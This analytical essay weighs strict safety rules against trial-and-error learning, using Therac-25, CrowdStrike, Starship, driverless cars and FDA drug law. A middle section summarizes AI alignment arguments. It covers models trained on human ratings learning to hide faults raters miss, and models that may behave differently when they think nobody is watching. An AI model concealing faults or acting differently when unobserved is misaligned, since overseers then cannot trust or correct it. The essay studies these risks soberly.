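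The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the settings didn't match. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied largely on software. One programmer had written it over several years, reusing some code from older models. The Therac-25 therefore had fewer parts, but it depended on complicated software for safety checks that simple hardware had done before.

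A typical treatment dose is about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. The known overdoses were far larger, though they hit small areas.

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
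| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer, with a badly damaged hip | Blamed a switch and modified it |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Survived with scars and a minor disability | Wrote that the machine couldn't have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of complications five months later | Called an overdose impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
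| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault after the hospital's physicist explained how |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died of complications in April | Found a different software fault |

The same fault caused both overdoses in Tyler. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons, and finished within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Only part of the software registered the change, so the turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed too low a dose, because the overdose had overwhelmed the sensors. In March the operator pressed the key to continue, as she did after the machine's many harmless stops, and the beam hit the patient again. Her instructors had told her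 that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

The fault behind the last overdose in Yakima was in a counter. While the operator prepared the machine, the software ran the same setup routine hundreds of times and added one to the counter on each pass. It checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" at exactly the moment it did, and the software skipped the check.

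AECL had been confident that the machine was safe. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without explanation, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. There had been six overdoses by January 1987, or about one for every seven years of a machine's use, even if all 11 machines had been running since the start of 1983. After the Hamilton accident, AECL claimed that its new switch arrangement had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although its engineers had never reproduced the failure. Partly because of this claim, the hospital's staff in Yakima believed that the machine couldn't have caused the injury in December.

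A consultant recommended an independent check on the turntable's position in September 1985, and Canadian regulators asked for one that November. AECL didn't agree to add one until after the sixth overdose. In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatments. AECL issued the final repair plan that July, which included hardware interlocks and a separate circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

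The Therac-20 is a good comparison because its software also contained the Tyler fault. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, new students kept blowing the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week, by editing treatments in odd ways. A physicist there traced this to the same error. The fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because that machine still had the old interlocks, which the Therac-25 lacked when the fault killed two people. Leveson and Turner concluded that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe, since there is always another error to find. Three decades later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

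### The CrowdStrike outage

Gabriel's approach is most likely to work when a failure is easy to repair, as a computer crash usually is. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

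CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of attack. The company regularly sends it small data files that describe new attack methods. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash. Since February, one kind of entry in the files had contained 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field accepted any value, as it did in all 12 automated test cases and in the first files that customers received. The new file was the first to require a particular value in that field. When the program tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

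A simple check that the list was long enough would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later. The company used a separate program to examine each file before release, but that program was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. Microsoft's certification tests covered each new version of Falcon with the data files available at the time, but not the data files released later.

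The computers failed together because they ran the same program and received the same file at nearly the same time. Linux and Mac computers didn't use that file, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that they kept working. The company withdrew the file after just 78 minutes, but too late for computers that had already crashed. Falcon starts early when Windows starts, so many of them crashed again on every restart. Somebody often had to repair each machine by hand, and it took ten days before about 99% of the usual number were back online. Restarting a computer is a minor inconvenience for one office worker, but a serious problem for an airline that has lost all its computers at once and can't restart them normally.

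CrowdStrike hadn't released these files in stages. If it had first sent the file to one in 1,000 of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. These files protect against new attacks, so staging their release leaves most customers exposed for longer. But a few hours' delay would have done little harm compared with the outage.

Most of the loss fell on CrowdStrike's customers and on the people who depended on them. Those people, including stranded passengers and patients whose operations were postponed, had not chosen CrowdStrike. Parametrix, an insurance analytics company, estimated that the largest 500 American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped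 the company's liability at less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the lawsuit proceed.

By August 6, 2024, CrowdStrike had introduced staged releases, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). It also gave customers more control over when they receive updates and hired two outside firms to review its code. In 2025 Microsoft began requiring security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually, and started testing a way for their products to run outside the core of Windows, where a crash does less damage.

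The outage shows that a company can't judge whether a failure is tolerable by imagining it on one computer. Gabriel praised software for spreading quickly, but every copy carries the same faults. Still, the outage is poor evidence for demanding exhaustive correctness from all software, since a basic check or a staged release would have prevented most of the harm.

### When people start looking for the rare case

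A failure can be rare because of how people use a design, so it can become more common if that use changes, even if the design doesn't. C is fast and simple partly because it doesn't check whether a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Gabriel acknowledged that C programmers learn to sacrifice some safety for performance. C++, the language of the CrowdStrike program that crashed, inherited this lack of checking. In 2019 Microsoft reported that memory errors accounted for about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year.

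Suppose one input in 10 billion triggers a particular memory error. Ordinary users will rarely encounter it, but an attacker who knows the input can trigger the error every time. Years of ordinary use without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the system is safe from attack.

For decades, such flaws were tolerable partly because few people had the skill and patience to find them. If finding a flaw takes $50,000 of an expert's time and an attack would earn $20,000, a criminal who cares only about money won't bother. If the cost of finding it falls to $1,000, the flaw becomes worth looking for, even though the program hasn't changed.

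AI models have now sharply reduced that cost. On April 7, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest that it reported at the time had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and, in an effort called Project Glasswing, gave access to about 50 organizations, including CrowdStrike, so that they could repair their software first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an extension to about 150 more organizations.

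Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, so its counts deserve some caution. The best evidence is in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, because outsiders checked part of it. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious. Mozilla also found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

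These figures cover every kind of security flaw, so they don't show how many were memory errors. Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting it, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* stresses. Even so, the results badly weaken the assumption that old flaws will stay hidden because looking for them is hard.

The same models make prevention cheaper, since a company can use them to look for flaws before it releases a program. In the Hand formula, the probability of harm rises and the cost of the precaution falls, and both changes favor more careful engineering. Software already in use benefits more slowly, because people still have to confirm each flaw, write a repair and get users to install it. By May 22, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic expected many more repairs within its usual 90-day deadline, but some maintainers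 had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

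## What rapid iteration needs in order to work

Slow repairs are a serious problem for anyone who plans to release a product first and fix it later. Premise 4 is that makers can't remove a danger by trial and correction without much harm or expense. The premise is false for most products. Umbrellas, for example, can improve without a law. Anyone defending strict rules for a particular product therefore has to show why learning from its failures would go badly.

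### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that trial and error usually makes a society safer than "trial without error", a policy under which nobody may introduce a technology before solving the problems it might create. Taken literally, that policy forbids every new technology, because nobody can know how a trial will turn out before running it.

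The policy can also cause deaths. Suppose old gas heaters kill ten people a year in a city, and a new design would probably kill one. If officials spend five years making sure the new design is safe, about 45 people will die who would have lived with the new heaters. Few people will blame the officials, because those deaths come from a familiar hazard.

Wildavsky used "anticipation" to mean predicting dangers and preventing them. He usually preferred resilience, which means coping with dangers as they appear and learning from them. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of his argument, explains that resilience relies on large numbers of people taking small risks. Some of them get hurt, but society learns about the hazard before committing to a response.

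Wildavsky did accept that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Irreversible harm fits this exception best, because nobody can recover from it. But he was wary of arguments that stretch the exception too far. People can imagine almost any new chemical causing an irreversible disaster, and if the smallest chance of disaster is enough to forbid a trial, chemists will be able to try almost nothing new. A usable exception has to depend on how learning from trials would fail.

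### Five conditions for learning from failure

Suppose a company starts selling bicycles with a new, lighter brake, and one of the brakes fails. The company can make its bicycles safe this way, at an acceptable price, only if five conditions hold:

1. Somebody notices the failure.
2. Engineers can find its cause.
3. The failure is survivable, both for the people it hits and for whoever has to correct it.
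4. The correction comes before the next exposure to the same danger.
5. The harm falls on people who agreed to the test.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine that overdosed six patients, shows how the search for a cause can fail. Its maker couldn't reproduce the early overdoses and told hospitals that such overdoses were impossible. CrowdStrike, the security company whose update crashed 8.5 million computers, found its mistake quickly and withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't help the computers that had already crashed.

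The harm a defect does before engineers fix it depends on how many copies of the product are in use. If a bicycle's brake fails once in 10,000 rides and the company has sold 100 bicycles that people ride once a day, a brake fails about every 100 days. A repair that takes 50 days will probably arrive before the next failure. If the company has sold 100,000 bicycles, ten brakes fail every day, and 500 more will fail before the repair is ready. The engineers will learn almost nothing from those 500 failures that they hadn't learned from the early ones.

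Rapid iteration also needs the consent of the people it puts at risk. Engineers can learn just as much from a brake that injures a pedestrian as from one that injures a paid test rider, but the pedestrian never accepted the risk and may get nothing in return. A company that doesn't bear the harm also has less reason to keep its trials small.

### What SpaceX learned from Starship's failures

SpaceX has developed Starship, the largest rocket ever built, mostly by launching it and fixing what broke. The rocket has a booster and an upper stage, called the ship, and the company wants to reuse both. By early December 2026, it had launched Starship 15 times. Five of those launches had failed, by a common count that mostly excludes problems during the return to Earth.

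| Flight | What went wrong | What the failure revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2023 | Engines shut down and the rocket spun; the launch wrecked parts of the pad | The pad was too weak, and the rocket stayed whole for 40 seconds after its self-destruct system fired |
| 2, November 2023 | The booster was lost after separation, and a fire cut the ship's communications | Releasing spare liquid oxygen in flight can feed a fire |
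| 7, January 2025 | Leaking propellant fed a fire, and the ship exploded | Vibration was several times stronger in flight than in tests |
| 8, March 2025 | Several engines cut out, and the ship spun and exploded | Engine hardware could fail and start a fire |
| 9, May 2025 | A reused booster broke up, and the ship leaked fuel and lost control | A booster may not survive flying at a high angle to the oncoming air |
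| 12 and 13, May and July 2026 | Redesigned boosters hit the sea at high speed | Their engines didn't restart reliably |
| 15, November 2026 | The booster ran low on fuel and had to land in the sea | The engines had slightly underperformed |

After Starship's first flight, the FAA (2023) listed 63 corrective actions, including redesigns to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger launch pad and more testing of the self-destruct system. On the 14th flight, in September 2026, Starship reached orbit for the first time and released 26 working satellites. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that on the next flight, which lasted 22.5 hours, the launch tower caught the returning ship in its mechanical arms for the first time.

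Starship meets several of the conditions unusually well. Its failures are obvious, and its instruments transmit data until shortly before the rocket is destroyed. Within hours of the loss of Flight 7, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, named a likely cause. No flight has carried a crew, and the company builds the next rockets before it launches the current one. Hot Air's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (2026) reproduces a post in which Musk said that the lost booster was already outdated and that losing it wouldn't delay the program. He planned to improve the engines and have the booster shut down its main engines about a second earlier to save fuel for the landing.

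Flight 7 also shows why a company might need real trials. SpaceX had tested the ship on the ground, but the vibration in flight was much stronger than those tests had suggested, Space.com reported in *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'*. Once engineers knew what to look for, they reproduced the vibration in a 60-second engine firing on the ground, according to Space Insider's *SpaceX Engineers Offer Lessons Learned*.

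It is less clear that the corrections came before the next flight put the public at risk again. SpaceX launched Flight 8 seven weeks after Flight 7, and the ship exploded at a similar point, though from a different fault. The FAA didn't accept the findings on Flight 7 until March 31, 2025, more than three weeks after Flight 8 failed (Space.com, *FAA closes investigation into SpaceX Starship Flight 7 explosion*). The agency can let a company fly again during an investigation if the systems that protect the public worked. This is reasonable only if the public really is protected, so that another failure would destroy only the company's rocket.

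### Debris over the Caribbean

The people under Starship's path hadn't agreed to be part of a test. ProPublica, a non-profit news organization, reconstructed what happened from agency documents, flight data and air traffic control recordings. When Flight 7 exploded on January 16, 2025, at least 11 planes were in the airspace that the FAA then closed, and they took up to 15 minutes to leave. Others circled outside and ran low on fuel. An Iberia flight from Madrid with 283 people aboard crossed the closed zone at its own risk because it couldn't wait.

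Debris fell over an area nearly the size of New Jersey and damaged a car in the Turks and Caicos Islands, but hurt nobody. Aaron Boley, who studies the danger space objects pose to airplanes, told ProPublica that a 300-gram piece could destroy an airplane. SpaceX said that all the debris landed inside the planned response area. The FAA reopened the airspace after about 86 minutes, but a SpaceX executive later told a conference that the debris took "hours" to reach the ground. Neither SpaceX nor the government has released the data that would show how close the debris came to any airplane.

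The FAA learned from these failures too. An hour and 40 minutes before Flight 8 launched, it told pilots where debris might fall, but at least five airplanes were still in the danger zones when the ship exploded. Before Flight 9, it closed a 1,600-nautical-mile corridor, warned that 175 or more flights could be affected, and had SpaceX launch outside peak travel times. The agency said no debris from that flight fell outside the closed area. SpaceX later moved the flight path farther south, over more open water.

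These measures made the same experiment much safer for outsiders without making the rocket more reliable. The FAA could have taken most of them before Flight 7, since Starship's upper stage had already exploded in 2023. After Flight 7, the largest American pilots' union asked for testing to pause until investigators found the cause. Pausing would have set SpaceX back some weeks and closing the airspace earlier would have delayed some airline flights, but either would have kept flight crews from being surprised.

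### Rules that let the rocket fail

American launch rules limit the expected harm to outsiders from each launch, but they don't require the rocket to work. The limits in the table come from eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, the government's online text of the regulation, as it stood in August 2026. A casualty means a death or a serious injury.

| Who is at risk | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
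| All members of the public outside aircraft, together | 1 expected casualty in 10,000 launches |
| Any one member of the public | 1-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty |
| Workers at neighboring launch operations, together | 2 expected casualties in 10,000 launches |
| Any one of those workers | 1-in-100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1-in-a-million chance of a hit by debris that could cause a casualty |

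The limit for the public as a whole lets a company make up for an unreliable rocket by flying it over fewer people. If a rocket fails on one flight in three, the limit allows an average of three casualties per 10,000 failures. If it fails on one flight in 100, the limit allows an average of 100 casualties per 10,000 failures, so the company can fly it over places where a failure would cause about 33 times as many casualties. A new rocket can therefore start over the ocean and fly over land once it has proved more reliable.

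An average can be low even when a rare accident could kill many people at once, so a separate rule covers severe outcomes. Most operators meet it with a system that ends the flight if the rocket strays. They can instead show that no reasonably foreseeable kind of failure would cause more than one casualty per 1,000 such failures, on average, or demonstrate that the rocket is reliable enough.

The protection for airplanes is weaker than it looks. At the limit, an airliner near a launch would face as much risk of disaster as aviation regulators originally allowed from all its systems combined over ten hours of flying. The limit also ignores how many people are aboard, so it is the same for a two-seater as for the Iberia flight. If debris had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting that flight and a hit would have killed everyone aboard, the expected number of deaths was 0.00028, nearly three times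 the limit for everyone on the ground combined.

A limit on risk per launch also permits more total harm as launches become more frequent. The FAA has approved up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas. If each carried the maximum risk allowed to the public, they would cause one casualty every 400 years on average. According to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, the agency expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, which would cause about one casualty a year at the same limit. In November 2026 the FAA proposed letting operators switch off the abort system during certain phases of a flight, and it plans a wider overhaul in 2027.

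### Driverless cars on public streets

Outsiders are harder to protect from a driverless car, because the company can't close the street for every test. The company has to decide how safe the car should be before it drives among people who never agreed to take part.

Measuring that beforehand takes an enormous amount of driving. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculates how much. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, a company's cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

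In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves argued against waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. They compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until cars are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and waiting never saved significantly more in the long run. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades.

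The reasoning is the same as for the gas heaters. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and self-driving cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of the driving, they save 400 lives a year, and a ten-year delay loses 4,000. The cars may also improve faster once companies can learn from real traffic. But Kalra and Groves's comparison assumes that the cars are 10% safer, which a regulator would have to establish. The number of deaths varies by chance by about its square root. For a 10% difference to be twice as large as that variation, the cars would need to drive far enough for human drivers to have killed about 400 people, which is nearly 37 billion miles. A regulator who approves the cars because of a 10% improvement is therefore relying on something other than death counts.

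The accident that ended the driverless taxi company Cruise shows how a small decision by a company can undo the learning that rapid iteration depends on. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

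Cruise had a record of the failure and soon understood it. It recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay put after such a crash. But its report to federal regulators left out the dragging, and Cruise later admitted filing a false report. California had suspended its driverless permits within weeks of the crash, partly because state officials said Cruise had misled them. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. A software update could correct the engineering fault, but the company failed because outsiders could no longer trust it to report the next one.

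Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has much better evidence. In a peer-reviewed paper published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with human driving in the same cities. They reported that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

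Waymo's employees wrote the paper, and matching its cars' routes to a human benchmark involves judgment, but the differences are large enough that a fair amount of error wouldn't erase them. The figures also matter for consent, because a pedestrian who never agreed to share the street with Waymo's cars is probably safer for it, whereas the passengers on the Iberia flight got nothing from Starship. The data are too sparse to compare deaths, since human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 in 56.7 million miles. Kusano and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence about injuries, but it supports a claim about deaths only if fewer injuries also means fewer deaths.

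### Faults that trials don't reveal

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) is about faults that go unseen, unlike an exploding rocket or a dragged pedestrian. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He argues that if trial and error can solve this problem, people will probably solve it, so researchers should concentrate on situations where trial and error can't.

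Trial and error can fail when people hide problems, often without meaning to. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. Suppose the program has 100 faults, of which 40 produce messages. The developers fix ten of these and delete the messages for the other 30. The dashboard now shows no errors, but 90 faults remain and customers will find them. Wentworth thinks AI companies make the same mistake when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, because the training rewards faults that the raters don't notice.

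People also may not know what to look for. In another of his examples, somebody asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. It works perfectly and he publishes the plans, never having thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Building a thousand more generators would only confirm that the design produces power. The danger becomes visible when somebody tries to build the bomb, and by then the plans are widely available.

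His historical example is leaded gasoline. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and the damage took decades of wide use to show, so a short laboratory test of an engine wouldn't have revealed it. The example supports his point about slow feedback, but it is weaker evidence that nobody knew what to look for. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and the following year scientists warned about the effect on the public. The United States didn't ban leaded gasoline for road vehicles until 1996. Trial and error failed partly because the harm built up slowly and buyers didn't judge gasoline by its effect on their health, and partly because the companies kept arguing for delay.

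A measure can also come to replace the goal. Wentworth takes this point from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. A police department can learn by trial and error what lowers the number of reports. It may find that discouraging victims from calling works better than patrols, and it can't tell from the number of reports whether there is less crime or just less reporting.

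### Partial iteration and stand-in experiments

Some readers replied to Wentworth that how well iteration works in a field depends on how quickly feedback arrives, how clear it is and how many attempts people get. A company or a regulator can improve all three. Public health officials could have gotten evidence sooner by tracking lead in children's blood from the start. Somebody could have paid a weapons expert to examine the fusion design before publication.

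Another reply is that researchers can iterate on a safe substitute for the dangerous trial, as carmakers do when they crash a car with a dummy in it. Christiano expects these experiments to teach researchers a lot about alignment. But he worries that developers can keep building more powerful systems even if the experiments leave the problem unsolved, because nothing forces them to stop.

Max Harms, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), imagines researchers starting with a powerful AI system that mostly accepts correction and carefully improving it until it always does. They would monitor its internal workings, run copies in isolation and test how it behaves when it seems to believe that nobody is watching. Harms considers the attempt reckless and puts its chance of success at about 11%. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether failure is certain.

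He compares the problem to finding out whether a student knows algebra. A few right answers prove little, since she may be cheating or reading the teacher's face. The teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an explanation, and each test she passes makes it more likely that she understands the subject. A critic in the discussion replied that people who measure one thing as a stand-in for another usually misunderstand how the two are related. The critic argued that passing the test may then be no evidence at all, and that it would be better to ignore the result.

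SpaceX's ground tests were a stand-in for flight, and they badly understated the vibration that destroyed Flight 7. A later ground test worked because engineers could compare it with data from the lost ship. Crash-test dummies are also useful because researchers can check them against many real injuries. When a disaster has never happened, engineers can only compare a stand-in with milder failures, as Waymo's researchers do when they count injuries, and look for reasons to think the worst failures have the same causes.

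## What strict rules cost

American drug law requires a company to test a new medicine on animals, and then on volunteers who have agreed to the risk, before selling it. Everyone else has to wait for the results. Premise 5 is that a rule like this costs less than the harm it prevents. The wait is one of those costs, and economists have tried to measure it.

### Two ways to be wrong about a medicine

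A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that is useless or harmful (a Type I error) or by rejecting or delaying one that works (a Type II error). With a fixed amount of evidence, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Rejecting every application, for example, would prevent all Type I errors but block every drug that works.

Regulators get more blame for bad approvals than for delays because people can identify the victims of a bad approval. If a new drug kills 50 people, their families may learn what killed them. But if the agency spends an extra year checking a heart drug, nobody can tell which of that year's deaths the drug would have prevented. As with the old gas heaters, officials get little blame for these deaths, so an official who fears a scandal has a reason to accept long delays.

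The COVID-19 pandemic was an exception, because everybody could see people dying while they waited for a vaccine. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study of drug regulation, found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

Thalidomide is the classic case for delay. Frances Kelsey, who kept it off the American market, was one of only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). When the FDA's 60 days to object ran out, Kelsey asked the manufacturer, Merrell, for better evidence. She thought Merrell hadn't shown the drug was safe, though she didn't necessarily think it was unsafe. Merrell's representative resented the delay, and until reports of deformed babies arrived, Kelsey seemed to be holding up a useful sedative needlessly. According to the FDA, thalidomide harmed more than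 10,000 children in 46 countries.

After the 1962 law, a drug no longer went on sale by default when a reviewer was slow. The FDA had 180 days to decide, and manufacturers now had to prove effectiveness with well-controlled studies, which compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. The law also required the FDA to review the drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938.

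### Fewer new drugs after 1962

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) examined how much of this fall the new law had caused and whether the law had left patients better off.

Peltzman built a statistical model from the years before the 1962 law. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market and the number of drugs already available. Extended past 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall in new drugs to the law. He found support in a comparison with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

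A fall in the number of new drugs could still benefit patients if the missing drugs were ineffective. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a drug that didn't work. But new drugs introduced just before the law made up 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. He concluded that doctors hadn't often been misled about whether new drugs worked.

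He then estimated that patients had lost $300 million to $400 million a year, based on the difference between what buyers would have paid for the new drugs and what they did pay. Even his most generous estimate of the money saved on useless drugs was $100 million to $150 million, and he thought the true figure was less than half that. Including a small rise in prices from weaker competition, the law amounted to a tax of 5% to 10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescriptions each year.

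The timing weakens Peltzman's first step. Introductions peaked at 63 in 1959 and had already dropped to 27 just before the law passed. Measured from 27, the fall to 16 is about 40%, compared with 61% from the earlier average. His model explains the drop to 27 without the law and predicts a recovery that never came, but it rests on only 15 years of data.

Peltzman's evidence about useless drugs also depends on doctors being able to recognize them. Many patients get better without treatment, so doctors will often see patients recover after taking a useless pill. Researchers run controlled studies for this reason. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed about 3,400 of the older products and found nearly a third of them ineffective. Many of the ineffective products were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman mostly left out of his estimates, but doctors had been prescribing them for decades.

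The largest omission from Peltzman's calculation is safety. It covers wasted money but not the value of preventing another thalidomide. If the harm to each child is valued at $10 million, the figure used earlier for a death in an air crash, the law would offset the annual loss he estimated, about $3 billion in today's money, by preventing a disaster on thalidomide's worldwide scale about once every 33 years. But Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the old law, so only disasters that the old law would have missed count as benefits of the new one. Peltzman studied safety separately and concluded that it made the law look worse.

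Later critics of the FDA have added other evidence. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. General inflation explains less than a doubling of the cost. Development times had risen from a couple of years to most of a decade. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which argues that the agency kills more people than it saves, also points to "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a condition the FDA hasn't approved it for. This shows that doctors can use drugs sensibly without official proof that they work, but it is weak evidence of what would happen without safety tests, because these drugs have already passed them.

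I think the fall in new drugs is too large to blame entirely on other causes. Peltzman was probably right that the law did substantial harm, but his claim that it did more harm than good is much less certain.

### How strict a trial should be

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates separately for each disease how strict the FDA should be.

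Regulators conventionally set the threshold for success in a drug trial so that a useless drug passes by luck 2.5% of the time. A 2015 version of the study, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, traces such figures to manufacturing, where inspectors use them to judge batches of goods. It would be odd if the same threshold suited both, because wrongly rejecting a good cancer drug leads to deaths, while the same mistake with a batch of goods wastes some money.

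The best threshold depends on how bad each error is for a patient. Let A be the harm of taking a useless drug with side effects, B the loss from going without a drug that works, and p the probability that the drug works, given the trial results. Approval does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × A

Montazerhodjat and Lo applied the same expected-loss rule to drug approval, measuring A and B on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death) with national statistics on deaths and disability. They put A at 0.07 for every drug. B was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which many patients survive with existing treatments. Approval is then worthwhile if the drug has more than a 9% chance of working for pancreatic cancer, or more than a 58% chance for prostate cancer. The threshold is lower for pancreatic cancer because a dying patient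 with no other treatment has little to lose by trying a drug that may fail.

| Disease | Loss from going without a working drug (B) | Best chance of letting a useless drug pass | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

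The 2019 version gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The conventional 2.5% threshold is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. The best trial for a deadly disease is also smaller, because recruiting more patients takes time and patients outside the trial die while they wait.

These percentages depend on the assumption that half of all drugs entering trials work. If only one pancreatic cancer drug in ten works, the same reasoning lowers the best figure for a trial of the same size from 27.9% to about 9%, which is still more than three times the conventional level. The model also gives every drug the same side effects, though a regulator could adjust A for each one. For a sedative that might deform babies, A is enormous and B is small, so the calculation would support Kelsey's decision.

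The FDA has four programs that speed up decisions on drugs for serious conditions. Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions that any of these programs loosens the statistical threshold.

### As low as reasonably achievable

Nuclear regulators limit the radiation dose that a plant's workers and neighbors can receive. They also require operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, a principle known as ALARA. This principle follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is safe. Under that model, a plant well below the legal limit can still reduce the expected harm by lowering doses further.

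How far to reduce radiation doses depends on what "reasonably" means. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and spares the public 10 person-rem a year, a unit that adds up everyone's doses. By the usual estimate, 2,000 person-rem cause about one death, so the filter prevents one death every 200 years, at a cost of $200 million. Analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, value avoiding a person-rem at about $5,200, or roughly $10 million per death. By that standard, the filter costs about 20 times what it is worth.

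If "reasonably" means what the plant can afford, a regulator can keep nuclear power from ever becoming cheaper than coal. Suppose a coal plant makes electricity for $60 per megawatt-hour and a nuclear plant could do it for $40. The nuclear plant could then spend up to $20 on reducing doses and stay in business. If its engineers find a way to save another $5, the regulator can ask it to spend that on reducing doses too.

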